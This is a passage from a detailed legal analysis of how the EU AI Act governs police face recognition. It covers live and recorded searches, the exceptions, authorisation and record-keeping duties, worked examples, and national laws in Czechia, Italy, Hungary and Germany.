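| Is it in real time? | Software screens visitors as they enter a concert | Police run the software on the concert video after an incident |
| Is the space publicly accessible? | A concert venue that charges for entry | A prison, a border crossing point or an online chat room |
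| Is it for law enforcement? | A shopping centre looks for shoplifters on behalf of the police | The same centre looks for shoplifters on its own account |

Identification is remote if people do not take an active part in it. A sign announcing the cameras is not enough to make their part active. They must consciously step in front of a camera positioned to invite them to do so. Identification with an officer's face-recognising body camera is remote if the officer films a demonstration with hundreds of participants.

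The Commission also gives the example of a nuclear plant whose entrance system checks whether a person is allowed in and, if they are not, compares their face with a watchlist of terrorists. It does not consider this remote identification, because the person chose to approach the camera. That is debatable, since the person agreed to an entry check and may not know about the watchlist.

A space can be publicly accessible whoever owns it, and even if entry requires a ticket or a minimum age. An airport can have both public and non-public areas, with the ban covering its shops and halls but not its passport control area. The ban would therefore not stop police at a border crossing point from using the kind of gait recognition that the PopEye project is developing, although it would apply on the road leading there.

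The Act takes its concept of law enforcement from the Law Enforcement Directive. The ban covers a private company only if it acts for the police, meaning that police instruct it on all major aspects and supervise it. Otherwise the GDPR applies, and the Dutch regulator has used it to stop a supermarket's live face recognition. The ban also does not cover a public body's search for a vulnerable missing person in a state where this is an administrative task, unless police suspect a crime.

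The ban covers only the use of such systems. Companies may sell them, and police may install cameras capable of face recognition without breaching it. In one of the Commission's examples, police install such cameras near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with the LGBT+ community. The Act allows this, and the ban applies only once police switch on live identification. This reading follows from the Act's text, but people walking past cannot tell whether live identification is on.

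### The three exceptions

Police may use live biometric identification when strictly necessary to find certain victims or missing people, prevent certain threats, or find suspects and offenders in serious cases.

The exception for victims covers searches for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. If a kidnapper is probably moving a child by car, police may search for the child's face, but only within an area and period they have defined. The exception also covers missing people. Adults have the right to disappear, so a report that an adult has left home does not justify a search without a further reason for concern, such as a suicide note or a serious illness.

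The exception for threats requires either a specific, substantial and imminent danger to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable. The Commission's example of a specific danger is a former student who plans a deadly attack on his old university, when police know his target and weapons. A general worry about crowds would not qualify. The wording on terrorism is looser, because the threat need only be foreseeable. Police also do not have to be looking for one particular person. The Commission accepts that they may search for several members of a group if there are concrete signs that these people plan an attack, even if police do not know where.

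The exception for suspects and offenders covers the 16 groups of offences in Annex II of the Act, and only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Because the threshold refers to the maximum sentence in law, a suspect who can expect 18 months may still qualify. The list includes terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. Robbery counts only if it is organised or armed. Burglary and fraud are not listed, so police may not use live face recognition to find a burglar, even with a picture of the suspect and a search limited to a small area and one weekend. National criminal codes use other names for many of these offences, and *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Law Enforcement Services* (Marciniak, 2025) identifies the crimes that qualify.

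The Future of Privacy Forum calls the three exceptions narrow, but the list of offences is not especially narrow, since it includes drug trafficking and membership of a criminal organisation, which many police forces deal with every day. Article 5(2) sets a tighter limit by allowing live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual".

In the Commission's example of a city festival, police may not scan everyone who enters in the hope of catching people wanted for drug offences, but they may be able to search for one wanted trafficker if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will come. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise lists police using mobile cameras to look for wanted people in a shopping centre as an example of a banned practice. Police would therefore break the ban if they ran a permanent installation like the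 one tested at Berlin Südkreuz against a general list of wanted people.

### What police must do before and after a live search

Police may use the exceptions only after their member state passes a law that specifies which of the three purposes, and which Annex II offences, justify a live search. The state must send the rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them, and the Commission warns that courts may refuse to enforce a law that the state has not sent. States may set stricter rules than the Act and, as EDRi points out, may ban live identification altogether, including by private companies.

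The police force writes a fundamental rights impact assessment. It covers more than the data protection assessment under the Directive because it must also consider rights such as freedom of assembly and a fair trial. The force describes the system and its purpose, how often it expects to use the system, and where the reference pictures come from. It sets out the risks for the person it is looking for, for the people in the database and for passers-by. It also explains who checks the results and how someone can complain about a mistake.

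Police write the fundamental rights impact assessment once, in general terms, and put the details of each operation in the request for authorisation. Since July 2026 they may copy or refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment, under changes reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This avoids duplicate work, but a force that copies everything from that document will probably have little on whether cameras deter people from attending a protest. The general duty to write these assessments has moved to December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. But Article 5(2) already makes the assessment a condition of live searches, and in 2025 the Commission advised police to follow the general rules before they apply.

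The force must also register the system in a secure, non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency, officers may start using the system before registering it, but they must then register it without undue delay. The Commission suggests that registering within 24 hours might be reasonable after an attack by a gunman.

#### Authorisation for each use

A judge or an independent administrative authority must then approve each use in advance. Recital 35 of the AI Act calls for an "express and specific authorisation", so one approval for a whole system would not be enough. If police learn that a terrorist is arriving by train at a main station where they have already installed suitable cameras, they still need an authorisation for that search.

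Police must give reasons for the request. The authority may approve the request only if objective evidence or clear indications convince it that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and targets are limited to what is strictly necessary. The European Commission says the area should not normally be a whole city.

A public prosecutor will often not be independent enough to authorise live identification. The Court of Justice held in 2021, in a case about access to phone data (C-746/18), that an authority involved in the investigation lacks the necessary neutrality. The Commission applies this ruling to live identification and extends it to investigating judges who supervise the police work. Under this reading, a prosecutor's order, which Germany's bill on internet face searches would accept, would probably not be enough for a live search.

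#### The 24-hour rule

In a justified emergency, police may start live identification before requesting authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. According to the Commission, the 24 hours generally start when police switch on the cameras and the system makes its first comparison. The system's log can prove when this happened.

If the authority refuses authorisation, police must immediately stop the search and delete all the data and results, including any reference database they built for it. If police challenge the refusal, the Commission suggests that a trustee could keep the data until a final decision.

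The rule sets a deadline for requesting authorisation but not for deciding on the request. A three-hour operation at a football match could be over before a judge has read the request, and a refusal could then lead only to deletion of the data. The Act does not say what happens to someone officers arrested during the operation. A defence lawyer could argue that police must discard the biometric match and any note of it, but by then officers may have found a weapon or a stolen phone on the person. National law has to settle whether police can use such finds as evidence.

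#### Reports

After each use, police must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. They may leave out sensitive operational data. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, including the number of requests that judges or other authorities decided and the results. The Commission then publishes annual figures for the EU. These will show whether judges or other authorities ever refuse a request, which is a fair first test of whether the approval requirement limits police use. They will probably not show where the cameras were, because the Commission considers that such details could reveal past or current investigations.

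### Recorded footage and Article 26(10)

The Act bans identification from recordings only when it is untargeted. It classes the systems as high-risk, which brings general duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a police force must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant to the system's purpose. A regulator could use this requirement against a force that keeps uploading frames too dark or blurred for the software. Article 26(10) adds specific rules for police.

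#### When police need permission

If police run a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of an offence, they must request authorisation beforehand, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. Three differences from live searches make this rule weaker:

- Police may ask afterwards without having to show that the case was urgent.
- The Act accepts an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court, but does not repeat the word "independent". A government could argue that a prosecutor or even a special unit of the interior ministry qualifies.
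- No authorisation is necessary for the first identification of a potential suspect, if it rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

The exemption for first identification covers most of the face searches that police make now. For example, a detective who has a camera image of a shop theft but no name is trying to identify a potential suspect for the first time, and the recording is an objective fact linked to the offence. Austrian police may search only when the face is their sole lead, so nearly all of their 2,818 searches in 2023 would probably have been exempt. The comparison of N.'s photograph in the Vienna protest case might also have been exempt, if the facts behind his arrest linked him closely enough to an offence.

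Police need authorisation when they already have a suspect and want to find that person in footage. French officers ran this kind of search when they loaded photographs of suspects into BriefCam after the riots of 2023. A judge's protection therefore covers a person whom police can already name, but not the thousands or millions of people whose faces they compare to find a name.

If the authority refuses, police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The wording does not make clear when the 48 hours start. The natural reading is that they start when police first use the system, since otherwise police would be asking permission for a search that had not begun.

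#### Untargeted searches and the record of each use

Under Article 26(10), police may never use systems that identify people from recordings "in an untargeted way", without any link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a real threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person. The link can be to any offence, however minor. Read broadly, the rule would let police run everyone in the footage of a demonstration through a database because somebody broke a window. But the article also limits each use to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, which weighs against that reading, since most of the demonstrators would have nothing to do with the broken window.

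In another example from the European Commission, someone organises a street protest without giving the notice that national law requires, an offence that carries at most six months in prison. Police compare images from city and metro cameras with photographs on social media. The Commission says the AI Act does not prohibit this, but in a footnote it doubts that the search would be strictly necessary under the Directive and refers to *Glukhin*, the Moscow metro case. A protester in this position would therefore have to rely on the Directive and human rights law.

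Police must document each use in the relevant police file and show the record, without sensitive operational data, to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request. They must also send both authorities annual reports, which may combine several uses. The duty to document also covers first identifications. If it had applied in France, officers could not lawfully have used BriefCam for years without recording it in their files. The Act does not require police to give the record to the defence, so its value to a defendant depends on national rules about access to the file.

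### The check by two people

Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification from a live or recorded remote biometric search until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The word "separately" should rule out a second examiner who merely countersigns the first one's opinion, and arguably one who has already seen that opinion.

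The Act lets EU or national law drop the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. A police force could therefore be exempt, while a stadium that lawfully uses face recognition at its gates would always need two people. Governments may be thinking of live alerts, when an officer has seconds to react and one trained person on the spot may be the best available. That reason hardly applies to recordings, and it does not apply at all in Germany, where at least two experts already check the results from the BKA's system.

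Even without the second check, Articles 5(3) and 26(10) both bar police from basing a decision that harms someone solely on the system's output. The Commission gives the example of police arresting and imprisoning a person because of a face match, without checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time, a check that would have helped David P.

### Systems already in use

Article 111 gives older systems extra time, which for public authorities runs to 2 August 2030. The wording the European Union adopted in 2026 grants this time to "operators", a term that in the Act covers users as well as suppliers. A police force with an older system can therefore argue that until that date it needs no authorisation under Article 26(10), no record of each search and no check by two people.

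The extra time ends early if the design changes significantly, but the Act leaves room for dispute about what counts as significant. A new screen layout would hardly count, but a new neural network probably should, because it changes which faces the system rates as similar, and earlier accuracy tests no longer apply. An update that adds face recognition to a program for sorting objects, as BriefCam's did, is an even clearer case. The BKA introduced a new version of its system in 2024, so an official judging a German search in 2029 would need to know what the manufacturer has changed since the end of 2027.

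Article 111 gives no extra time for the ban on live identification, which applies to old and new systems alike.

### How long a delay turns a live search into a recorded one

Under the AI Act, police who search after a "significant delay" face more lenient rules than those who identify people live. The Act does not define this delay. The European Commission says it should be judged case by case, but that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them.

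The same delay can therefore have different legal results. Spectators at a football match stay for about two hours, so a search of stadium footage that is ten minutes old would still count as live. A pedestrian on a shopping street, walking at about 1.4 metres a second, is about 170 metres away after two minutes. If "the place" means the stretch of pavement that the camera shows, police could wait two minutes, search the recording and send a patrol to find the person nearby. They could do this without a judge's approval, even to catch a shoplifter.

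That reading would defeat the purpose of treating short delays as real time. It makes more sense to treat "the place" as the area in which police can still act on the result, such as the whole station or the surrounding streets. The Commission supports this by describing real-time systems as a way for police to react quickly and follow people's movements. A judge could ask whether officers were standing by to stop the person when the result arrived. Software that processes a camera's video in five-minute blocks, all day, would then count as live.

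The Commission says that an officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and submits the picture for an immediate search may breach the AI Act's ban on live identification, depending on the circumstances. German officers who send queries through the app developed in Hesse would have to consider this before secretly photographing people in the street.

The digital rights organisation CDT Europe rejected the distinction between live and recorded identification while the Act was still a draft. According to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*, it called the difference "arbitrary" because police could stockpile images of faces and identify the people later. In Recital 32 of the Act, the legislators justify the distinction on the grounds that live results have immediate effects and leave little opportunity to check or correct them.

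That reason is sound for someone whom officers are about to stop by mistake. It does not apply to someone whose visit to a clinic or a protest the police want to discover, because searching the footage the next morning reveals just as much. The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring each search of recorded footage to relate to a specific offence. It does not limit how much footage police may store before a search, which remains a question for data protection law.

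### How the two sets of rules came about

The Commission's original 2021 proposal already limited its ban on police identification to live use. A presentation of the proposal published by the Council of the EU lists "real-time" identification by police in public places among the prohibited practices, but not identification from recordings.

The European Parliament wanted stricter limits than those in the final Act. Pingen, in *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*, reports that Parliament voted on 14 June 2023 to ban live identification in public places without exceptions, and to ban identification from recordings except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's prior approval. The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to add exceptions for live use, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

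The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, wanted fewer limits on the police. By November 2023 Parliament was considering allowing limited live identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. The two sides reached a deal in December after three days of talks. An investigation described in Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* later named France as the main force behind the exemptions for police and border agencies.

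#### Svenja Hahn's objection

The full legal text, drafted in the Council under Spain's presidency, followed on 22 December 2023. In January 2024, Svenja Hahn (not the Hahn whose thesis covers German face searches), a German liberal who had followed the talks for her group in the European Parliament, objected that the text departed from the deal on crucial points. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, she said it let police use face recognition on recordings without a court's approval, and that this had not been part of the agreement.

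Her description of the result is largely right. The final Act exempts first identifications from authorisation, lets an administrative authority give it in place of a court, and allows police to request it after the search has started. It also omits the list of serious crimes that was in Parliament's position of June 2023.

It is harder to establish whether the drafters broke the December deal. According to Biometric Update, the deal allowed remote identification in public places with a court's approval and for a strictly defined list of crimes. Those conditions now apply to live searches, but it is unclear from this description whether the negotiators meant them to cover recordings too. The negotiators reached a political agreement before anyone had written out the full text, so the two sides could remember the deal differently.

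Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, defended the outcome in general terms. "It was long and intense, but the effort was worth it," he said after the December talks, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*.

The exemption for first identifications also has a practical defence. Germany's criminal police made 313,500 face searches in 2025, or about 1,250 per working day. Judges could not examine that many requests carefully, and routine approvals would protect nobody. Police have long compared crime-scene fingerprints with their files without asking a judge. The Act also adds duties that section 98c of the German code does not contain, such as recording each search.

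But the number of searches is large partly because they are allowed for minor offences. Parliament's version would have avoided much of the burden by excluding shoplifting and insults. The legislators could also have kept the exemption but limited it to serious crimes, which would have given judges no extra work. On this point, Hahn's criticism is stronger than the defence. Member states can still exclude minor offences, because Article 26(10) allows them to pass stricter laws.

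### A robbery at a station, searched for live and the next day

Suppose a man threatens a passenger with a knife at a main station at 18:10 on a Friday, takes her phone and runs into the crowd. A platform camera has a clear picture of his face, but nobody knows his name.

#### The live search

Police want to search for him live through the station's cameras. This meets all four conditions of the ban, so they need an exception. Armed robbery is on the Annex II list, and the state must punish it with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The state must also have a law that allows live searches for this offence, and the force must already have written its impact assessment.

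Officers can use the picture from the platform as a reference database of one person, even if they don't know the man's name. If they switch on the system at 18:25 without an authorisation, they have to show that there was no time to get one, and must request it by 18:25 on Saturday. They also have to limit the search, for example to this station and three hours. The Commission accepts that police may extend a live search to the stations where departing trains arrive, but its example is an attack on a Christmas market that killed 12 people, and a stolen phone would be a much weaker reason.

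Searching for one face produces few false alerts. In the second phase at Südkreuz, the systems together wrongly flagged 0.34% of the people checked against a list of perhaps 300 volunteers, which suggests about one false match in 90,000 comparisons. Südkreuz's cameras recorded about 26,000 people a day, or roughly 3,250 in three hours. If the rate stayed the same, a three-hour search for one man would have about a 4% chance of producing even one false alert. Police would more likely find nobody because he had already left.

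#### The search the next day

On Saturday police take the best frame and compare it with the national database. The man left long ago, so this is a recorded search. Because it is a first identification based on footage of the offence, Article 26(10) would require no authorisation. The police would still have to show strict necessity under the Directive and point to a national law that covers the comparison.

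The risk of a false match is now much greater. At the rate assumed earlier, a search of the German file would return seven or eight wrong candidates on average. The live search would have briefly scanned a few thousand passers-by, while this one compares the robber with millions of people who were not at the station.

If the examiners settle on a name and police then want to search a week of station video to see where this man went and whom he met, they would need authorisation because they are now looking for a known suspect. They would have to request it within 48 hours at the latest. A judge could ask whether searching a week of video is necessary for a robbery that lasted a minute.

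| Rule under the AI Act | Live search on Friday | First database search on Saturday | Search of a week's video for the named man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offences | Annex II, maximum of at least four years | Any | Any |
| Who approves | Judge or independent authority | Nobody | Court or administrative authority |
| Latest request | Beforehand, or 24 hours in an emergency | None | 48 hours |
| After a refusal | Stop and delete everything | Not applicable | Stop and delete linked data |
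| Record | Notice to two authorities | Police file and annual report | Police file and annual report |

If the robbery happened today, the rules in the last two columns would not yet bind police, and only the Directive and national law would govern Saturday's searches.

If the robber had no knife and acted alone, the live search on Friday evening would be illegal, however good the picture, because ordinary robbery is not in Annex II. Police could still run the frame through the national database once he had left the station. But if they did so at 18:40 and sent officers to meet his train at the next stop, they would be using a recording to do what the ban on live searches is meant to prevent, and a court would have to decide whether 30 minutes was a significant delay.

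## National laws on live face recognition

The AI Act bans police from using live face recognition unless their member state has passed a law allowing it under the Act's exceptions. Without such a law, the ban applies even when police are looking for a kidnapped child. Governments have responded in different ways. Czech police switched a system off, Hungary widened its rules on recorded pictures, one German state started scanning faces in a city district, and Italy wrote a decree that divided its governing coalition.

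### Prague airport

Czech police ran face recognition cameras at Václav Havel Airport in Prague from 2018, comparing passengers with photographs of wanted and missing people. The digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium complained that no law provided for this. The police switched the system off in August 2025, six months after the AI Act's ban took effect, and the Czech data protection authority concluded that they had run it unlawfully.

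Some of the searches had purposes that the Act allows, such as finding a missing child or a murder suspect. But the Czech Republic had no law on live identification, and a general list of wanted people would not have met the Act's requirement that searches target specific people. A new Czech law could therefore allow individual searches at the airport, but not the old system unchanged.

In a similar case before the AI Act existed, Belgium's federal police tested face recognition at Brussels Airport in 2017. The body that supervises police data found that they lacked a sufficient legal basis, and data protection law was enough to stop the trial.

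### Italy

#### The rejection of SARI Real Time in 2021

Italy's interior ministry bought SARI Real Time, the live counterpart of SARI Enterprise, to compare faces from cameras in a chosen area with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people. Before police put it into use, the data protection authority, the Garante, rejected it in an opinion of 25 March 2021.

The Garante found that no Italian law allowed police to process biometric data in this way. It also objected that the cameras would scan everyone present, including people at political demonstrations who were of no interest to the police, and that this could turn targeted surveillance into mass surveillance.

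False alerts increase with the size of the watchlist, which supports that objection. At the rate estimated from the Berlin Südkreuz trial, one false match in about 90,000 comparisons, a person walking past a camera linked to 10,000 faces would have about a 10% chance of setting off a false alert. At a station with 26,000 passers-by a day, that would mean about 2,700 false alerts a day. A list of ten people would produce about three.

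In December 2021 Italy's parliament suspended the use of face recognition cameras in public places, and it later extended the suspension to the end of 2025. Police systems approved by the Garante, the national data protection authority, were exempt, but SARI Real Time, the police's live face recognition system, did not have that approval.

#### The draft of June 2026

A September 2025 law empowered the Italian government to regulate police use of AI by legislative decree, a procedure in which parliamentary committees give opinions but do not vote on the final text. The cabinet approved a draft on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament on 24 June. The government's explanatory report, *Relazione illustrativa* (2026), described the draft as adapting Italian law to the AI Act.

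The text is in the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). It had two procedures for live searches:

| Point | Threats and missing people (Article 8) | Suspects and fugitives (new Article 359-ter of the Code of Criminal Procedure) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom police may look for | People linked to a specific serious threat; missing people; victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Suspects and fugitives in Annex II cases with a maximum sentence of at least four years; certain victims |
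| Who applies | Police chief, provincial commander or head of a central service against organised crime | Public prosecutor |
| Who approves | Chief prosecutor of the district | Judge for preliminary investigations |
| Longest approval | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable |
| Emergency | Police tell the prosecutor, if necessary orally, and start; written request within 24 hours; decision within another 24 | Prosecutor or, failing that, officers start; request to the judge within 24 hours; decision within another 48 |

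In an emergency, police could search for two days before a prosecutor decided, or for three days before a judge did. Both periods comply with the AI Act, which sets a deadline only for requesting authorisation. The draft set no limit on the number of renewals, so prosecutors or judges could extend a search for months if they gave written reasons each time.

The approval had to define the area and name or describe the people police were looking for. Police could build the reference database from their own files, lawfully obtained pictures, or other public bodies' files that they could access. The draft banned databases built through untargeted scraping. Logs of each live search had to be kept unaltered for five years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months.

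The draft also left it to the interior minister, together with the justice minister, to set minimum accuracy requirements, checks for bias and the technical information that police must attach to each request. Article 9 gave no deadline for these rules. Without them, a prosecutor would have little basis for judging whether a particular product was reliable enough.

Police had to notify the Garante after each use, but the judicial authorities could delay the notice by three months and extend the delay once. The regulator might therefore learn of a search six months after it ended, long after the police had deleted the pictures.

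#### The prosecutor's role

Critics objected most strongly to the prosecutor's power to approve preventive searches. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) points out that elsewhere in criminal procedure a neutral judge gives this kind of approval, whereas the prosecutor represents one side. The European Commission's reading of the Court of Justice's 2021 ruling on phone data (C-746/18) supports the objection.

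The Italian government has a stronger case than many others would for letting prosecutors approve these searches. Italian prosecutors are magistrates, and the constitution protects them from instructions by ministers, so they fit the AI Act's term "judicial authority" quite naturally. In a preventive search, there may also be no criminal case yet to which the prosecutor is a party. Italy already lets prosecutors approve preventive phone taps, and Article 8 copies that procedure.

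That answer is weaker when the search concerns a planned attack. Planning an attack is usually a crime, so the office that approves the search may soon prosecute the person it finds. A search for a missing pensioner does not raise this problem. An Italian court could therefore accept the prosecutor's approval in some cases and not in others, or ask the Court of Justice to decide.

Article 8 also applied a rule on preventive wiretaps, Article 226(5) of the provisions that implement the Code of Criminal Procedure. It lets investigators use the results as leads but not as evidence, and bars them from mentioning the results in the investigation file. A court therefore cannot convict someone on a preventive face match, but a person arrested after such a match, and their lawyer, may never learn of it.

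#### The database of people at events

Article 10 of the draft, on recorded footage, allowed police to add face recognition for reasons of public order wherever the law already permitted video surveillance. They could switch it on after an offence to identify people already suspected of committing it. A designated police officer would be responsible for this, without approval from a prosecutor or judge.

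Paragraph 3 was the controversial part. At places or events with special security needs, the system would process the face of everyone who entered and store the biometric data for seven days. It would also store the names and seat numbers from their tickets. If someone threw a flare, police could identify them by name by comparing their face with this database. Organisers could pay for the equipment and lend it to the police free of charge.

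After each match in a full stadium of 40,000, police would have held 40,000 named face records, nearly all of people who had done nothing wrong. The government could reply that nobody would search the records unless an offence occurred, and that police would keep them for only a week. But the Court of Justice did not allow Bulgaria to collect biometric data routinely even from people accused of crimes, so it would be hard to justify collecting it from every spectator.

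In July, *AI Act all'italiana* (Padella, 2026) singled out this database, the live searches and the rules on categorising biometric data. Padella welcomes limits on police AI in principle but warns that the draft's exceptions, ambiguities and weak controls could make the EU guarantees ineffective, after the digital omnibus had already weakened them.

#### The Commission's warning

On 30 July 2026 a European Commission spokesperson, commenting on the dispute in Italy, called face recognition in publicly accessible spaces a prohibited practice and said the Commission did not want AI used to track people's daily movements, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). The spokesperson added that they did not have all the facts about the Italian decree and were not prejudging it.

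Sources in the prime minister's office replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law, including the AI Act, and constitutional guarantees, with checks by the judicial authorities. They said Italy had been the first country in Europe to adopt a comprehensive AI law. The lower house's European affairs committee postponed its vote on the draft, although its Senate counterpart had approved it the day before.

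The warning was less specific than some headlines suggested. *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) also lists the three purposes for which the Act allows live searches, and the Italian draft largely copied them. The spokesperson's statement did not address the prosecutor's role or the database of spectators. It therefore has little weight as a legal ruling on the draft, but it seems to have had a political effect.

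#### The text adopted in August

The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports that the subject had caused tension among the governing parties and with the opposition, and that the cabinet made some changes after the EU intervened. Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) describes a week of friction between two of the governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia.

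The largest change concerned events. Vinciguerra reports that cameras in squares and stadiums and at marches may still record, but police may not process the footage biometrically in advance. They may apply face recognition to the stored pictures only after an offence, and must delete them after seven days. This is an improvement, because most events end without a serious offence and police then make no face templates of the people there. After an offence, though, the software may still have to process every face in the footage to find the suspect.

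il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) summarises the new safeguards as a double check by prosecutor and judge, no permanent biometric archive and deletion after seven days. The double check may not be as new as it appears. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said that prosecutors and judges would divide the control between them, without explaining how. The June draft already did this, with prosecutors approving preventive searches and judges approving searches for suspects. Il Post, citing the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that the procedure for preventive searches stayed the same.

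In another change, according to Il Post, police must build a separate reference database for each purpose and delete it when the authorisation expires. Article 8 of the draft had expressly required deletion only when a search broke the rules or failed to get approval.

Vinciguerra also writes that after an offence, police may use the software only to confirm the identity of an existing suspect, not to search huge image archives for one. Whether this rules out searches for unknown people depends on what "suspect" means. A man filmed throwing a flare can be a suspect before anyone knows his name, and the draft allowed police to identify people suspected on the basis of video. If the final text kept that wording, police could still use the software to find an unknown person's name, but only if that person was visibly linked to the offence.

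#### The start in autumn

Rinaldini (2026) analysed the decree for a criminal law journal in September, before Italy's official gazette had published it. The rules entered into force on 30 September, according to *Da oggi la Polizia può usare le telecamere IA* (2026), a summary of a Fanpage article by the news aggregator Zazoom. Italian laws normally take effect 15 days after publication, so the gazette probably published the decree in mid-September.

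The decree's entry into force did not itself put live face recognition into use, although McConvey (2026) described it as a deployment the next day in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*. Police still need a suitable system, an impact assessment, an entry in the EU database and approval for each search. No live search under the decree has been publicly documented so far, so there are no results to judge it by.

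### Hungary

Hungary extended police use of face recognition on pictures they already have, without passing a law on live searches. In March 2025 its parliament banned assemblies that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality or gender change to minors. In the same package, it allowed police to use face recognition for every petty offence. Previously they could use it only for crimes and for petty offences punishable by confinement.

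Hungary's change took effect on 15 April 2025. Attending a banned assembly is a petty offence punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Police can send a picture of a participant to the state's forensic institute, which compares it with the national register of facial images. No judge has to approve the search. Since the register covers most of the population, police could in principle identify nearly any Hungarian who marches without a mask.

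Police banned the Budapest Pride march under these rules. The city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event, and on 28 June 2025 well over 100,000 people took part. The police later said they would not take action against participants, so the march gives no evidence of how well the software works in a large crowd. The threat of a fine may still have kept some people away. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026.

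Hungarian and European rights groups argue that the system falls under the AI Act's ban, because police could obtain a match while a demonstration is still going on. Members of the European Parliament also asked the Commission to act. If police did use the system this way, none of the exceptions would apply, because attending a banned march is not an Annex II offence and carries only a fine.

Hungary's best defence is that the search is recorded, not live, because the institute compares still pictures afterwards. From December 2027, Article 26(10) will require recorded searches to be linked to a criminal offence. Hungary could argue that petty offences qualify, because EU law gives "criminal offence" its own meaning. The Court of Justice, for example, has treated traffic offences as criminal under the GDPR even though Latvian law classed them as administrative.

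Even if Hungary wins both arguments, it must still show strict necessity under the Directive and comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. A Hungarian marcher's case would closely resemble *Glukhin*, the Moscow metro case, which the protester won.

In June 2025 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, concluded that the 2021 law containing the restrictions behind Hungary's ban on Pride marches breaches EU law. The extended power to use face recognition is in other acts and covers all petty offences, so ending the ban would not by itself end that power. A lawyer has to check both sets of rules as they stood on the day of the search.

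### Germany

In Germany, the federal parliament makes the rules for investigating crimes, while the states make most of the rules for preventing danger. A state can therefore allow live face searches to find a missing child or prevent a planned attack, but it cannot create a general power to use them to find robbery suspects. The federal bill on internet face searches would not create that power either, because it expressly excludes comparison with live data.

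#### Frankfurt's station district

Hesse changed its police law in December 2024 and in July 2025 became the first German state to start regular live face recognition. Cameras in the district around Frankfurt's main station compare the faces of passers-by with pictures of particular people. Police may use the system to find missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to prevent terrorist attacks. A judge has to approve each search.

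Formally, this is close to what Article 5 allows. The area is limited, a judge decides, and the reference database contains only people for whom police have approval. The state can also say that the software immediately discards the data of everyone who does not match.

In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar argument about police cameras that read number plates. It held that checking a plate against a wanted list interferes with the driver's rights even if there is no match and the system deletes the data at once. A face scan reveals more than a plate check and is harder to avoid. Hesse therefore has to justify scanning everyone in the district, not just the people police are looking for.

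The choice of district makes this harder. The station district is known for its open drug scene and sex trade, and people go there for medical help and advice as well as for work. Someone who needs help with an addiction may avoid a clinic if cameras scan every visitor's face on the way. The state can answer that trafficked women and missing teenagers are especially likely to be there. That is a good reason for an individual search, but a weaker one for scanning the district day and night, because it would apply at any time.

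#### Saxony's system on loan

Saxony's police have a system called PerIS, which photographs people and vehicles with high-resolution cameras and compares faces and number plates with those of suspects. They developed it to fight cross-border crime around Görlitz, on the Polish border. The cameras can stand at the roadside or be hidden in parked vehicles. Saxony has lent the system to police in Berlin and other states for secret surveillance.

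In 2024 the Berlin authorities acknowledged that the system compared faces with a delay of a few seconds. Prosecutors relied on general provisions of the Code of Criminal Procedure, including those on long-term surveillance and computerised searches for people who match a profile. None of them mentions live face recognition. Saxony's data protection commissioner, Juliane Hundert, doubted that they were sufficient.

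The police's legal position has been even weaker since February 2025, when the AI Act's ban began to apply. A delay of a few seconds does not take the searches outside the ban, and these general provisions do not meet the Act's conditions for an exception. Even when police are watching only a few suspects at one address, the system also compares the faces of neighbours and delivery drivers. The cases often involve organised crime that would appear on the Annex II list, but police would still need a national law authorising the searches.

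### Ireland, Denmark and Sweden

Ireland has split its legislation on police face recognition into two bills, the first on recorded footage and the second on live use. The first dates back to December 2023, a few weeks after riots in Dublin left the police, the Garda Síochána, with a huge amount of video to watch. It would let them use face recognition on recordings when investigating serious offences, if a senior officer approves and a person checks the results. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties opposes police face recognition, partly because it makes errors and partly because it is unclear which pictures police could lawfully search.

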